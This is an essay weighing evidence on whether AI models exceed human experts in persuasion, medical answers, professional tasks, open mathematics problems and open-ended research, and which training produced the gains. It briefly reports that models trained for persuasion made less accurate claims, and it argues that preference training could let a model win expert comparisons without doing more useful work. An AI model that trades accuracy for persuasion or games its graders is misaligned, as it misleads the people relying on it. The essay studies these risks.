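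The reward also differed from the one in ordinary RLHF. Participants reported their opinions before and after a conversation, and the reward model learned from the difference rather than from comparisons of replies or judgments of which seemed persuasive. In Silver and Sutton's terms, that is a grounded reward, like a report from someone who has eaten the cake. The experiment used the reward to select replies, not to train the Llama models by reinforcement learning. It shows that feedback from people can make a model more persuasive, but it doesn't show that rating answers has the same effect.

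The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make the models' claims less accurate, which the reward didn't measure. A grounded reward avoids relying on raters who may misjudge how a reply affects opinion, but it doesn't ensure that the reply is true.

### Work that experts judge

Most professional work has no outcome as easy to measure as a donation, so researchers ask experts to judge it. OpenAI built its HealthBench test, released in May 2025, with 262 physicians, who wrote criteria for good answers in 5,000 realistic health conversations, such as whether the answer tells someone with certain symptoms to seek emergency care. A language model then checks each answer against the criteria.

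Physicians who wrote answers without AI help scored below the best models. OpenAI also asked physicians to improve answers written by its models. They raised the average score of answers from its September 2024 models, but not of answers from the models it released in April 2025.

That is a striking change in seven months, but a high score doesn't show that patients would be healthier. Doctors don't usually write long replies to strangers in a chat, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. A physician might also make a change that helps the patient but doesn't raise the score. HealthBench compares finished models, so the improvement between September and April could have come from larger or better pretraining, longer reasoning, human feedback or training on medical criteria.

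*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, covers a much wider range of work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done, and experts compared the models' output with a professional's. The best models tested were approaching the professionals in quality. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professional in 70.9% of comparisons.

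An expert's preference is weaker evidence than a measured result, because the expert sees the work but not what happens when someone relies on it. Suppose a model and an accountant each prepare the same 100 spreadsheets. The model's version is neater in 70 of the 100 pairs, but 15 of its spreadsheets contain a serious mistake, compared with five of the accountant's. If a mistake takes an hour to find and the expert has ten minutes, the expert may well prefer the model's work 70% of the time, even though a client who used the spreadsheets would prefer the accountant's.

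A judge can also make the opposite error by distrusting an unfamiliar but better method. In either case, the comparison measures what experts notice and value. Preference training optimises something very similar, so a model could learn to do well on the comparison without producing more useful work.

GDPval also shows that models can perform better without more training. Patwardhan and colleagues improved performance by letting models reason for longer, giving them more background on the task, and providing more supporting software and instructions. None of these changes involves human feedback. Anyone comparing two models' scores would have to hold these factors constant before attributing a difference to training.

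### Problems nobody had solved

The best evidence that models can add to what people know comes from mathematics, because a proof of an open conjecture can't have come from the training text. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom selected from 652 open problems on the site. He chose problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them.

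The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of 72 hours and $300 of computing, and can consult 476,000 older mathematics papers but not the internet. GPT-6 Astra, the only model named in Adamczewski and Bloom's summary of the results, solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%).

Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures and failed on the other 66 with the time and money it had. Recent models get near-perfect scores on other mathematics tests, but no one who had seriously tried these conjectures had solved them, so each solution meets the hardest of the standards for exceeding people. Bloom estimated that AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

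These successes are unusually reliable because a program checks the proofs, and no rater's impression of the argument affects the score. Bloom reviewed the Lean statements produced for the project by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, and the other statements came from an established public library. According to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the program accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the agreed statement using permitted axioms.

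By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, and many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results in areas including geometry, algebra and computer science. One contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a much-studied conjecture about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results that the company considered significant enough.

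OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, considers the one-prompt claim unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

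Mathematicians found problems quickly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and reports that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, some to repair proofs.

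About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, and Sutherland is most worried about the rest. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem are hard for the model. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to release the work. Engadget says the panel confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that it hasn't endorsed them.

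Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper. This is probably not fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), because Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

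They also have to check whether the ideas are new. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that each advance solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Using existing ideas doesn't make a proof wrong, and human mathematicians do it all the time, but it affects how much of the discovery can be credited to the model.

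On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more results. It released the model's work on two of them, the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science. The third is a 1,147-page proof that the Yang–Mills theory in physics has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists decide what to do with it. Other specialists cannot yet read the proof, so the result is unverified.

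The verified results are strong evidence that a model that starts from human text can go beyond what people know. One correct proof of a previously unsolved problem is enough to show this, even if other manuscripts contain errors. Those errors do affect how far a mathematician can trust the next proof.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

OpenAI has disclosed very little about how it trained the model that wrote the manuscripts. In September, the company said an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. That remark doesn't identify the reward, which could have come from proof checks in Lean, known answers, another model's judgements, human ratings or some combination.

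An earlier OpenAI model offers limited evidence about how the company trained its 2026 model. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander Wei, who led that work, credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more computing to think about each problem, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). His colleague Jerry Tworek said the team had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. We can't tell from the term "general-purpose" whether every reward came from an exact check, and OpenAI may have trained its 2026 model differently.

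There are reasons to doubt that ordinary human ratings account for most of OpenAI's results. Few people could judge new proofs in an obscure field quickly enough to rate thousands of them. AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have also shown that reinforcement learning without human raters can greatly improve mathematical reasoning. Checkable rewards are therefore a plausible but undocumented explanation for OpenAI's results. Human feedback might still have helped the model explain its arguments or persist with a problem. To measure that contribution or rule it out, researchers outside OpenAI would need a version of the model trained without human feedback.

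### Research without an answer key

A mathematician working on an open conjecture knows exactly what to prove. In much research, people also have to decide which question to ask and what evidence would settle it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this kind of research, using two AI papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public. One was about how to describe and control the personas a language model can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

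For each of two questions, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers on the conference's six-point scale and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas also resembled those of the original researchers. But within ten hours they dropped their most ambitious ideas because of small, weak tests, and they never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. One tried a handful of signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their money for model use.

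The agents could also have learned more from criticism. The researchers set up a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This suggests that the models recognised weak research better than they could improve it, which is when training on a judge's verdicts can help. But a reviewer that rejected every paper would have produced the same record, and the experiment included no good papers to test it on.

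Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But the evidence comes from only two research questions. The reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers, and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Their verdicts are also expert judgements, so they have the same weakness as the GDPval comparisons. But some of the faults don't depend on taste. Both papers broke the page limit, and one generalised from a few failed tests.

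The Claude agents that improved weak-to-strong training could test each idea against a score as often as they liked, while the agents in the NeurIPS projects had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth more work. This difference fits the view that today's models do best where someone can check the result, during training or afterwards. It doesn't show which training is responsible, because Kirgis and colleagues tested finished models and didn't vary their training. The agents' failures, like OpenAI's proofs, are therefore not evidence about RLHF specifically.

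The table applies the same test to each case. "Not separated" means the study used finished models without isolating the effect of any one reward.

| Task | Human standard | Result | Reward known to be used | What can be attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing political opinions by text | Elite debaters | AI ahead by 4.6 points; level with coached debaters when held to human speed | Not separated | Much of the lead to the volume of information; none specifically to human feedback |
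| Raising donations by text | Professional canvassers | AI raised gifts by 21.3 pence per person, canvassers by 6.6 | Not separated | No particular training stage |
| Changing opinions with Llama models | None | 2.3 points more with a reward model choosing replies | Predicted change of opinion | The gain to selection using measured effects on people; no lead over experts |
| Answering health questions | Physicians' written answers | Best models ahead; physicians couldn't improve the 2025 models' answers on average | Not separated | No particular training stage |
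| Professional tasks in GDPval | Experienced professionals | GPT-5.2 matched or beat them in 70.9% of comparisons | Not separated | Some gains to longer reasoning, context and supporting software |
| Selected Erdős problems | No known solution | GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 | Not separated | New proofs to the whole system; no particular training stage |
| OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts | Open research problems | 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals; about 42% of main results formalised | Not disclosed | Checkable rewards are plausible but unconfirmed |
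| Open-ended AI research | Standard of a leading conference | Original researchers rejected both papers | Not separated | No lead to explain; no particular training stage to blame |
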